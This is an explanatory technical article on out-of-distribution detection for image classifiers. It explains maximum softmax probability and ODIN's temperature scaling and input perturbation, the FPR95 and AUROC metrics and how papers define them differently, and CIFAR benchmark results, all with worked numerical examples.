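# Out-of-distribution detection: ODIN, split conformal prediction and spike count patterns compared

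## What out-of-distribution detection is and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that are unlike a machine-learning model's training data, and a component that does this is called an OOD detector. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, programs that assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. These programs return a class even for pictures of things that are not on the list. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that labels a user's selfie as a dish. It also mentions self-driving cars, which should warn the driver and hand over control when an object absent from the training data appears.

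A separate component is necessary because of the way classifiers compute their answers. For an input $x$, a classifier with $K$ classes first computes one raw number per class, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

These probabilities always sum to one over the known classes, so the classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of the above". For example, a classifier for cats, dogs and horses might produce the logits 6, 2 and 1 for a photograph of a cat. The exponentials are about 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probability of "cat" is 403.4/413.5, or 97.6%. A photograph of an aeroplane might produce the logits −1, −5 and −6. Each is 7 lower than before, but the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probability of "cat" is still 97.6%.

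In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed images of random noise to a classifier for handwritten digits. On average, the classifier assigned its predicted digit a probability of 91%.

### New classes, changed appearances and outliers

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. Almost any new photograph differs from the training photographs in some way, so this definition is only useful once it is clear which differences count. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual division into semantic and covariate shifts. A semantic shift introduces classes that the classifier never learned, such as when a cat-and-dog classifier is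 given a picture of an aeroplane. A covariate shift changes how known classes look, for example from photographs to cartoons or from handwriting to type.

The classifier should treat the two differently. No label on the list is right for the aeroplane, so the classifier should make no prediction. A cartoon cat is still a cat, and users generally want the classifier to label it as one. Most OOD research is therefore about new classes, and *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts a blurry picture of a dog as in-distribution. Yang and colleagues give medical images as an exception, because a cautious hospital may want the program to reject any scan that deviates from the training data, whatever it shows.

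Zhang and colleagues supplied a formal definition, which they noticed the earlier literature lacked. A distribution is OOD if, for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there is a region that contains more than $\delta$ of its probability and an arbitrarily small amount of the ID probability. In effect, nearly everything drawn from it falls where the training distribution has almost no probability. The regions are sets of input–label pairs. A car is OOD for a dataset of animals because a car with the label "car" never occurs there.

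Within semantic shift, researchers distinguish near OOD inputs, which resemble the training classes, from far OOD inputs, which plainly differ from them. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) gives the example of a wolf, which is near for a classifier that has a class "dog". *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) uses a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes such as flowers, fish and vehicles. The near OOD inputs come from CIFAR-10, a sister collection with ten other classes such as cats, ships and trucks, and the far OOD inputs are house numbers from the Street View House Numbers dataset (SVHN).

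The line between near and far OOD data depends on the benchmark. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of a common suite of tests, near datasets differ from the training data only in their classes, while far datasets also have an obviously different style. Version 1.5 kept a division by content for the CIFAR collections. Zhang and colleagues found such a division too ambiguous for ImageNet's 1,000 very diverse classes, so they grouped the unfamiliar datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. Near OOD is therefore harder on ImageNet by construction. Greater distance does not always make detection easier. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds an "extreme" group beyond far and notes that some detectors still perform poorly on it. In general, though, detectors that work on an already trained classifier are highly effective on far inputs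 and weaker on near ones as of November 2026, according to *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026).

OOD detection differs from outlier detection, an older problem in statistics. In outlier detection, an analyst has a complete set of observations, some possibly contaminated, and looks for those that differ markedly from the rest. There is no previously trained classifier, and "normal" means whatever most of the observations look like. In OOD detection, the training data define what is normal, new inputs arrive later, and the classifier must still classify the familiar ones correctly. Open-set recognition is nearly the same problem as OOD detection. Yang and colleagues find that the two differ mainly in how researchers usually test their methods. Open-set researchers split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, while OOD researchers bring in other datasets.

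### A score, a threshold and an action

Nearly all detectors have the same form. A scoring function $S$ turns each input into one number. The detector compares that number with a threshold $\lambda$ and flags the input if it falls on the wrong side. For a score on which high values mean familiar, the rule is

$$\text{flag } x \text{ as OOD if } S(x) < \lambda, \quad \text{otherwise accept it.}$$

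Some researchers, including Zhang and colleagues, define the score the other way round, so that high values mean unfamiliar and the inequality flips. The surrounding system may reject a flagged input, ask a person, or switch to a safer mode of operation. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, call the threshold a safety-critical design choice, since it determines which inputs are flagged.

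The simplest score is already there in the classifier's output. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the probability of the top class, known as the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_{k} \, p_k(x)$$

The cat with logits 6, 2 and 1 scores 0.976. If another aeroplane produces the logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and its score is 7.39/11.11, or 0.665. With a threshold of 0.9, the detector accepts the cat and flags this aeroplane. It would wrongly accept the aeroplane from the earlier example, with logits −1, −5 and −6, because that one also scores 0.976. MSP relies on the observation that trained classifiers tend to give familiar inputs higher top probabilities, but this doesn't hold for every input.

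MSP is a post-hoc detector: it works on a finished classifier without retraining. Yang and colleagues consider this important in practice because retraining can be too expensive for a system already in production. MSP also remains the baseline for later methods, including ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. ODIN also computes the maximum softmax probability, but first rescales the logits and slightly changes the input.

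The abbreviation SCP names two unrelated methods. In statistics it stands for split conformal prediction, which uses held-out familiar examples to set the threshold on any score, with a guaranteed average false-alarm rate. In research on spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons exchange short pulses called spikes, it stands for spike count patterns. *A Novel Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection Approach for Spiking Neural Networks* (Martinez Seras, Del Ser and colleagues, 2022) presents this detector, which compares the neurons' spike counts with the typical counts for the predicted class.

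### Error rates, FPR95 and AUROC

A detector can make two kinds of mistake. The false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts as ID. Ten invented MSP scores are enough to compute both rates and the two summary measures that most papers report.

| Inputs | Scores (high means familiar) |
|---|---|
| Five ID inputs | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.62 |
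| Five OOD inputs | 0.93, 0.75, 0.66, 0.55, 0.40 |

With the threshold at 0.70, one of the five ID inputs scores below it (0.62), so the false-alarm rate is 20%. Two of the five OOD inputs score above it (0.93 and 0.75), so the miss rate is 40%. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 removes the false alarm but accepts a third OOD input, which raises the miss rate to 60%. Every choice of threshold trades false alarms against misses.

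FPR95 is the miss rate (the share of OOD inputs accepted) when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only five ID inputs, the toy detector must accept all of them to reach 95%, which puts the threshold at 0.62. Three of the five OOD inputs (0.93, 0.75 and 0.66) score above that, so FPR95 is 60%. Without the ID input that scored 0.62, the threshold would rise to 0.90 and FPR95 would fall to 20%. FPR95 therefore depends heavily on the least typical ID inputs, which number in the hundreds in real test sets.

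AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves across all values. The area equals the probability that a random OOD input ranks as less familiar than a random ID input. The toy set has 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. The three highest ID scores each exceed all five OOD scores, which gives 15 correctly ranked pairs. The 0.90 exceeds four OOD scores and the 0.62 exceeds two, for a total of 21. AUROC is therefore 21/25, or 84%. Guessing gives 50%, perfect ranking gives 100%, and a value below 50% means that the score tends to rank OOD inputs as more familiar than ID inputs.

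AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, so it can be high even when the probabilities themselves are meaningless. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment, the noise images that received 91% on average still gave MSP an AUROC of 90%, because real digits tended to score even higher. With printed letters instead of noise, the average was 92% and the AUROC 85%. MSP did much worse on text. A program trained on the *Wall Street Journal* to label words as nouns, verbs and so on gave words from weblogs an average top probability of 93%, and the AUROC was 61%. Hendrycks and Gimpel remark that the weblogs were unusually close to the training text, so this is an early measurement of how hard near OOD is to detect.

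Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how rare OOD inputs are. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20% catches 80 of them but also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar inputs. Only 80 of its 575 flags, about 14%, are correct. Some papers therefore also report AUPR, the area under a curve of precision (the share of flags that are correct) against recall (the share of OOD inputs caught), which changes with the proportion of OOD inputs in the test.

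AUROC also does not measure how far apart the two groups of scores lie. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated detectors with perfect AUROC, some with a wide gap between familiar and unfamiliar scores and some with almost none. When there is almost no gap, a slightly wrong threshold is enough to ruin the result. None of these measures show whether the classifier labels the accepted inputs correctly, so its own errors need to be counted too.

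### What "false positive" means

FPR95 is short for "false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate", but papers differ in which inputs they count as positive. Liang and colleagues treat ID images as positive, so a false positive is an OOD image classified as ID, and FPR95 is a miss rate, as in the calculation above. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) treats OOD examples as positive, so a false positive is an ID example flagged as OOD, and FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD examples.

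Exchanging the labels changes the "FPR95" of the toy scores. To detect all five OOD inputs, the threshold must rise just above 0.93. Two ID inputs (0.90 and 0.62) then fall below it, so "FPR95" is 40% instead of 60%. The AUROC stays at 84%, because exchanging the labels and reversing the score leaves the ranking of each pair intact.

Papers throughout the literature disagree about which class is positive and which error to report. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, count ID as positive and report the false-alarm version, which under their labels is a false negative rate, "FNR@95". Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list the first OpenOOD among the papers that treat ID as positive, but the text of version 1.5 treats OOD as positive. Zhang and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Gimpel as precedent for that choice, although the image experiments in that paper first treat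 ID as positive and then report AUPR both ways. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines FPR95 as the share of OOD samples mistaken for ID, then describes it as a propensity for false alarms, which is the opposite error. Anyone comparing two published FPR95 values has to check the definition in both papers.

The miss-rate version has a practical advantage because its threshold depends only on familiar data, which the builders of a system have. The false-alarm version needs a threshold that catches 95% of a particular set of OOD inputs, so the threshold changes from set to set. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to tuning the threshold for each set because a working system needs a single threshold, chosen before anyone knows what unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

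### Dataset pairs

Researchers test a detector on pairs of datasets because they cannot test it on every kind of unfamiliar input. One dataset supplies the training classes and the familiar test images, and another, with no classes in common, supplies the unfamiliar ones. To keep the classes separate in the CIFAR-10 test in OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues left out 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, because they overlapped with CIFAR classes.

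The AUROC for a pair of datasets can depend on which one is familiar. Fort and colleagues scored images by their Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the network's internal features for an image lie from the nearest class average, relative to the usual spread of those features. With one of their networks, the AUROC was 82% when CIFAR-100 was familiar and CIFAR-10 unfamiliar, and 96% when the roles were exchanged.

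The choice of unfamiliar dataset matters even more. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested two detectors for CIFAR-10, each with one fixed threshold that accepted 95% of familiar test images. ODIN missed 4% of Tiny ImageNet, 11% of a set of indoor and outdoor scenes (LSUN), and 51% of the house numbers in SVHN. SNGP, a network with a different kind of output layer, missed 14%, 5% and 5% respectively. ODIN would therefore look better than SNGP in a test on Tiny ImageNet alone, but much worse in a test on SVHN alone.

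Tajwar and colleagues ran a larger comparison on 16 pairs, using the same network design throughout and no OOD images for tuning. No detector beat any other on all 16. The Mahalanobis score came closest, with a higher AUROC than MSP on 14. They also built two small artificial datasets to show why no universal ranking should exist. In the first, the OOD points lie far from both the training points and the boundary between the classes. A classifier's probabilities grow more extreme with distance from the boundary, so MSP scores ranked every OOD point as more familiar than every ID point, giving an AUROC of 0%. A score based on distance to the training points reached 100%. In the second, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, next to a few stray ID points, and MSP reached 100% while the distance score reached 32.5%.

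MSP measures whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose. Li and colleagues draw the more radical conclusion from failures like these that this is a different question from whether the input is out-of-distribution. An ambiguous but familiar picture causes a false alarm, and an unfamiliar picture with features typical of a known class causes a miss. Distance scores have the same problem, because training does not encourage a network to learn features that its task does not require. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above guessing, as nothing in the training task separates cats from dogs.

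The argument is strong for a network trained only on its own few classes, but weaker for one first trained on more varied data. Fort and colleagues took networks already trained on ImageNet-21k, a very large collection of labelled photographs, and adapted them to CIFAR-100. On the near test against CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from the previous best of about 85% to 96%, which matches the researchers' estimate of their own performance at telling the two sets apart by eye. Evidently, features from earlier training can help a network make distinctions it would not learn from the final task. But a collection that large very probably includes cats, ships and trucks, so the network may already have seen the CIFAR-10 classes, even though they were not part of the CIFAR-100 task. Li and colleagues accept that simple scores such as MSP remain competitive on benchmarks, but deny that larger models or more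 data remove the underlying mismatch.

Several generations of detectors have not produced a general winner. *MOOD* (November 2026) describes it as a settled finding of the image literature that rankings change with the dataset, the network that produces the features and the type of shift. Even so, *SABRE* (2026) identifies a recurring assumption that a detector's success on a benchmark is stable and can be relied on in deployment. Tajwar and colleagues had a counterexample in 2021, when the Mahalanobis score beat MSP on 14 of 16 pairs, but on only 7 of the same pairs when they repeated the comparison with a tenth of the training images.

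## ODIN: temperature scaling and input perturbation on small images

ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks", refines the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of an already trained classifier. As with MSP, a high score means the image is familiar. Before computing the probability, ODIN divides the logits by a large constant, called the temperature, and changes every pixel of the image very slightly. Neither step alters the classifier. ODIN uses the changed image only for the score, and the label still comes from running the classifier on the original image.

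### The algorithm

For an image $x$ with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the score at temperature $T$ is

$$S(x;T) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

With $T=1$ this is MSP. The method of Liang and colleagues has five steps:

1. Run the classifier on the image, divide the logits by $T$ and compute $S(x;T)$.
2. Compute the gradient of $\log S(x;T)$ with respect to the pixels, which gives the rate at which the log probability changes as each pixel gets brighter.
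3. Move each pixel by a small fixed amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score: $\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x \log S(x;T))$.
4. Run the classifier on the changed image $\tilde{x}$ and compute $S(\tilde{x};T)$.
5. Accept the image as ID if this score exceeds the threshold, and otherwise flag it as OOD.

The sign function in step 3 keeps only the direction of the gradient, so pixels with large and small gradients change by the same amount. Liang and colleagues tried values of $\varepsilon$ up to 0.004. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, 0.004 is about one of the 256 levels in an ordinary digital image, which is too small a change for a person to see.

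The perturbation comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. An attacker changes the pixels to lower the probability of the true class, whereas ODIN changes them to raise the probability of the predicted class, so it doesn't require the true label. ODIN takes more computation than MSP because it runs the classifier twice per image instead of once and also computes a gradient.

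### Why a high temperature helps

Suppose a classifier with three classes produces the logits (10, 8, 0) for a familiar image and (6, 3, 3) for an unfamiliar one. The familiar image could show a dog that looks a little like a cat and nothing like a truck.

| Temperature | Score of familiar image (10, 8, 0) | Score of unfamiliar image (6, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.909 |
| 2 | 0.727 | 0.691 |
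| 10 | 0.457 | 0.403 |
| 1000 | 0.3347 | 0.3340 |

At $T=1$ the unfamiliar image wrongly scores higher than the familiar one. The order is correct at temperatures above about 1.45. At $T=1000$ both scores are close to 1/3, the value for three equally likely classes, so a threshold that separates them has to lie between 0.3340 and 0.3347. The small gap does not affect AUROC or FPR95, because both depend only on the order of the scores.

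The wrong order at $T=1$ comes from the exponentials in the softmax. If the top class's term in the denominator is scaled to 1, then for the familiar image "cat", whose logit is 2 below the top, adds $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$, while "truck", at 10 below, adds only 0.00005. MSP therefore depends almost entirely on the gap between the top two logits, and it would hardly change if the truck's logit were −100 instead of 0. At a high temperature, the gap between the top logit and every other logit affects the score.

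A Taylor expansion makes this precise. Let $\Delta_k = z_{\max} - z_k$ be the gap between the top logit and the logit of class $k$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{z_{\max}/T}$ gives

$$S(x;T) = \frac{1}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\Delta_k/T}}$$

If $T$ is much larger than the gaps, each exponent is close to zero, and $e^{-a} \approx 1 - a + a^2/2$. Write $U_1$ for the mean of the $K-1$ gaps between the top class and the others, and $U_2$ for the mean of their squares. Then

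$$S(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{K - \frac{K-1}{T}\left(U_1 - \frac{U_2}{2T}\right)}$$

The score rises with the expression in round brackets. In the example, the familiar image has gaps of 2 and 10, so $U_1 = 6$ and $U_2 = 52$. The unfamiliar image has two gaps of 3, so $U_1 = 3$ and $U_2 = 9$. At $T=1000$ the expression is 5.97 for the familiar image and just under 3.00 for the unfamiliar one, almost equal to their mean gaps.

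The argument depends on measurements that Liang and colleagues made on a network trained on CIFAR-10, because the algebra alone doesn't imply that familiar images have the larger mean gap. If the labels in the example were exchanged, $T=1$ would give the right order and $T=1000$ the wrong one. In the measurements, familiar images tended to have a larger $U_1$. Among images with a similar $U_1$, the familiar ones also had a larger $U_2$, because their gaps varied more. For a CIFAR-10 picture of a dog, the logit for "cat" was close to the highest logit and those for vehicles were far below. For a picture from Tiny ImageNet, one logit was high and the others were close together.

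A larger $U_2$ lowers the score, so at moderate temperatures it partly cancels the advantage that $U_1$ gives to familiar images. Raising $T$ shrinks the $U_2$ term. Once that term is negligible, raising $T$ further has little effect, and in the experiments the improvement levelled off above about $T=100$. Liang and colleagues proved that, without the perturbation, the detection error approaches a constant as $T$ grows, and that this constant depends on the score only through $U_1$.

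So at $T=1000$ the softmax is an indirect way to rank images by their mean gap. A separate group, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), dropped the softmax in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* and used the mean gap itself as a score, called LogitGap. They found the same pattern in another network trained on CIFAR-10. For familiar images, the top logit averaged 9.02 and the others averaged −0.12, a gap of 9.14. The gap was 7.29 for CIFAR-100 images and 4.67 for the house numbers in SVHN.

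A high temperature squeezes the probabilities together, but this matters little for detection because the order of the scores still approaches the order of the mean gaps. Liang, Hou and colleagues argue that the squeezing loses information. In their test with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the average FPR95 over six OOD sets was 34.9% for LogitGap, 37.2% for MSP and 63.8% for ODIN. LogitGap normally leaves out the lowest-ranked classes, whose logits overlap heavily between familiar and unfamiliar images, and doesn't perturb the input. Either difference could explain why ODIN did so much worse. The result also shows that a score close to the mean gap over all classes can do worse than MSP on some networks.

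### Temperature in calibration

Temperature scaling is better known as a way to calibrate a classifier, which means adjusting its probabilities to match its accuracy. When a well-calibrated classifier gives its predictions a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are correct. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved that raising the temperature always makes the classifier's output more uncertain, and that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes the predicted class.

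Calibration and ODIN use the same formula for different purposes and with very different temperatures. To calibrate a classifier, one chooses the $T$ that best fits the correct labels of held-out familiar images. *STAMP* (2026) describes this for a range of ImageNet models, using 2,000 held-out images. The highest fitted temperature among the models with a working classifier was 1.37.

At $T=1000$, a classifier with ten classes gives every image a top probability of about 10%, even if 95% of its predictions are correct. Huang, Geng and Li (2021) therefore warn in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* that ODIN's scores may no longer be meaningful as confidence in the prediction. A system that shows users a probability has to compute it separately from the ODIN score.

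High temperatures have also helped on data other than photographs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Wireless Multimodal Foundation Models for 6G ISAC* (2026) reports that, in a model for wireless sensing and communication, unfamiliar inputs scored as high as familiar ones at a temperature of 0.1, while a temperature of 100 separated the two groups.

### Why the perturbation helps

The perturbation raises the score of almost every image. It improves detection only if it raises the scores of familiar images more. For a small $\varepsilon$, another Taylor expansion gives the size of the increase:

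$$\log S(\tilde{x};T) \approx \log S(x;T) + \varepsilon \, \lVert \nabla_x \log S(x;T) \rVert_1$$

The last factor is the 1-norm of the gradient, the sum of its absolute values over all pixels. Each pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in its favourable direction, so it contributes $\varepsilon$ times the absolute value of its gradient.

Two invented images of three pixels each have equal scores. The gradient of the log score is (2, −1, 0.5) for the familiar image and (0.4, −0.2, 0.2) for the unfamiliar one, so the L1 norms are 3.5 and 0.8. A perturbation with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ raises the log score by about 0.035 for the familiar image and 0.008 for the unfamiliar one, so the familiar image now ranks higher.

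Liang and colleagues measured these norms on a network trained on CIFAR-10. Familiar images tended to have larger norms than images from most of the OOD sets, even among images with the same softmax score. The perturbation therefore adds information that the score alone does not contain. The paper has no theory of why familiar images tend to have larger norms, but the result fits earlier work on adversarial examples, in which small changes to familiar images had large effects on the classifier's output.

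The two approximations can be combined. At a high temperature, $\log S$ is a constant plus a multiple of $U_1/T$, so its gradient is the same multiple of $\nabla_x U_1/T$. Up to higher-order terms, ODIN then ranks images by

$$U_1(x) + \varepsilon \, \lVert \nabla_x U_1(x) \rVert_1$$

The temperature no longer appears, so its exact value hardly matters once it is large. $\varepsilon$ still matters because it sets the weight of the gradient norm relative to the mean gap. With $\varepsilon = 0$, only the mean gap remains. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, detection gets worse, probably because the expansion stops being accurate.

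### Results with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Liang and colleagues tested ODIN on two common image classifier designs: a DenseNet with 100 layers, in which layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers, and a Wide ResNet with 28 broader layers. They trained each design once on CIFAR-10 and once on CIFAR-100, using 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels from each dataset. On test images from the dataset it was trained on, the DenseNet mislabelled 4.8% for CIFAR-10 and 22.4% for CIFAR-100, and the Wide ResNet mislabelled 3.7% and 19.9%.

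There were seven OOD sets. Tiny ImageNet and the scene collection LSUN supplied two each, one of small patches cropped from the photographs and one of whole photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The fifth contained shrunken photographs from iSUN, another scene collection. The last two contained random pixel values, drawn from a uniform distribution in one set and a Gaussian in the other. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, first for MSP and then for ODIN.

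| OOD set | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7 → 4.3 | 67.8 → 17.3 | 38.9 → 23.4 | 66.6 → 43.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 40.8 → 7.5 | 82.2 → 44.3 | 45.6 → 25.5 | 79.2 → 55.9 |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3 → 8.7 | 69.4 → 17.6 | 35.0 → 21.8 | 74.0 → 39.6 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 33.6 → 3.8 | 83.3 → 44.0 | 35.0 → 17.6 | 82.2 → 56.5 |
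| iSUN, shrunk | 37.2 → 6.3 | 84.8 → 49.5 | 40.6 → 21.3 | 82.7 → 57.3 |
| Uniform noise | 23.5 → 0.0 | 88.3 → 0.5 | 1.6 → 0.0 | 98.2 → 0.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 12.3 → 0.0 | 95.4 → 0.2 | 0.3 → 0.0 | 99.2 → 1.0 |

ODIN had a lower FPR95 than MSP in all 28 combinations. In the paper's headline result, for the DenseNet with CIFAR-10 and cropped Tiny ImageNet, FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3% and AUROC rose from 95.3% to 99.1%. The improvement was smaller on the Wide ResNet, although it was the more accurate classifier. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, ODIN still missed around half of the shrunken photographs.

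For the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, MSP missed 99.2% of the Gaussian noise images even though its AUROC was 84.3%. Most noise images scored below most familiar images, but nearly all scored above the FPR95 threshold, which is set so that only 5% of familiar images fall below it. ODIN reduced the miss rate to 1.0%.

ODIN also tended to raise false alarms on images that the classifier was more likely to mislabel. When the threshold was set to accept 80% of CIFAR-10 test images, the DenseNet correctly labelled 98.5% of the accepted images but only about 82% of the flagged ones, so some of the false alarms prevented a wrong label from being accepted.

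### New classes from the same collection

All seven OOD sets differ from the CIFAR images in more than their classes. The noise images don't look like photographs, and the cropped images often show only part of a scene. Liang and colleagues therefore ran a harder test in which only the classes differed. They randomly split the classes of CIFAR-100 into 80 for training (CIFAR-80) and 20 held out (CIFAR-20).

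On this test, ODIN lowered the DenseNet's FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1% and raised its AUROC from 76.6% to 77.8%. The Wide ResNet's FPR95 fell by a similar amount, from 80.4% to 78.3%. The networks don't explain these small gains, because ODIN reduced FPR95 on cropped Tiny ImageNet from 72.9% to 22.7% with the same DenseNet, trained on the same 80 classes.

Some of the difficulty arises because familiar and unfamiliar images can produce similar logits. A picture of a red pepper from CIFAR-20 produced nearly the same logits as one of an apple from CIFAR-80, and in both cases the second and third logits were close to the top one. If two images produce the same logits, no temperature can separate them. For CIFAR-20, the tuning procedure chose $T=1$ and a perturbation of at most 0.0002 on every network, so the best version of ODIN was almost the same as MSP.

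With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, ODIN lowered FPR95 from 57.1% to 47.2%. With the roles swapped, FPR95 fell only from 81.8% to 81.4%. ODIN's large gains on other photographs are therefore weak evidence of how well it recognises a new class in otherwise similar images.

### Tuning on the unfamiliar images

The main objection to the original results is that Liang and colleagues tuned $T$ and $\varepsilon$ separately for each OOD set. They set aside 1,000 images from each set, tried ten temperatures and 21 perturbation sizes on them, kept the combination with the lowest FPR95, and tested ODIN on the remaining images. A working detector cannot have separate settings for each kind of unfamiliar image. MSP has no such settings to tune, so the comparison favoured ODIN.

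In an appendix, Liang and colleagues reply that the choice of tuning set hardly matters. They tuned ODIN on one OOD set and tested it on the others, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. On the DenseNet, six of the seven tuning sets gave identical results. Tuning on the seventh, cropped LSUN, raised the FPR95 for shrunken Tiny ImageNet from 7.5% to 14.9%, still far below the 40.7% of MSP. On the Wide ResNet, the FPR95 for shrunken Tiny ImageNet ranged from 25.5% to 32.9% depending on the tuning set, compared with 45.6% for MSP.

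The best part of this reply is that random noise worked nearly as well as photographs for tuning. A developer could generate noise instead of collecting real examples of unfamiliar images. But the experiment covers only CIFAR-10. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the best temperature was 1 on both noise sets and 1,000 on all five photograph sets, so a developer tuning on noise would have chosen a different setting. The experiment also leaves out near OOD images, and the settings that worked best for CIFAR-20 were very different from those for Tiny ImageNet.

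Huang and colleagues later ran ODIN with one fixed setting, $T=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0.004$, on smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Averaged over four OOD sets, its FPR95 was 39.1% for CIFAR-10, compared with 60.5% for MSP, and 73.4% for CIFAR-100, compared with 82.7%. ODIN therefore did better than MSP on average without separate tuning, but its CIFAR-100 results varied widely between OOD sets. Compared with MSP, it lowered FPR95 from 66.3% to 26.1% on cropped LSUN but raised it from 86.3% to 94.8% on the house numbers in SVHN.

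### Generalized ODIN

In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) tried to remove the need for OOD data. They fixed $T$ at 1,000 and chose $\varepsilon$ using only familiar images, picking the value that gave held-out ones the highest average score after the perturbation. They reasoned that familiar images respond more strongly to the perturbation, so a value that raises their scores a lot should also widen the difference between their scores and those of unfamiliar images.

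They also changed the classifier. An ordinary softmax allows only for the known classes, so in terms of probabilities it computes

$$p(\text{class} \mid \text{ID}, x) = \frac{p(\text{class and ID} \mid x)}{p(\text{ID} \mid x)}$$

For an unfamiliar image, the numerator and denominator should both be small. If they are 0.09 and 0.10, the result is 0.90, and the classifier looks confident. Hsu and colleagues wanted the network to compute the two separately so that a detector could use the numerator.

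Their network therefore computes each logit as a quotient, $z_k = h_k(x)/g(x)$. It computes the divisor $g(x)$, a number between 0 and 1, from its internal features. This divisor acts like a temperature that varies from image to image. In the most robust version, called DeConf-C, $h_k(x)$ is the cosine similarity between the image's features and a learned direction for class $k$. Training uses only familiar images and the usual loss function. The OOD score is the largest $h_k(x)$, not divided by $g(x)$. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that this structure encourages $h_k(x)$ and $g(x)$ to behave like the probabilities in the formula but does not guarantee it.

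The next table gives their DenseNet results as FPR95. They reported the share of OOD images detected, which is 100% minus FPR95. "ODIN, OOD tuning" is the original method with settings tuned separately for each OOD set, and "ODIN, ID tuning" uses the new rule for choosing $\varepsilon$.

| Familiar data | OOD set | MSP | ODIN, OOD tuning | ODIN, ID tuning | DeConf-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 52.6 | 7.6 | 48.1 | 4.2 |
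| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, shrunk | 43.7 | 3.8 | 40.8 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 59.5 | 13.8 | 51.3 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 77.7 | 57.4 | 40.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, shrunk | 76.3 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 81.1 | 29.4 | 64.7 | 23.0 |

With CIFAR-10, ODIN lost nearly all of its advantage over MSP when it had no access to OOD images. This seems to contradict the appendix of the original paper, in which even noise was good enough for tuning. One possible reason is that the smallest of the six perturbation sizes Hsu and colleagues tried was 0.0025, while the best values in the original DenseNet experiments with CIFAR-10 were 0.0014 or 0. The results also varied greatly between training runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points over three runs for shrunken LSUN. The figures for the original method come from another paper's DenseNet, so differences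 between the networks may explain part of the gap. With CIFAR-100, the new rule gave better results than OOD tuning on two of the three sets.

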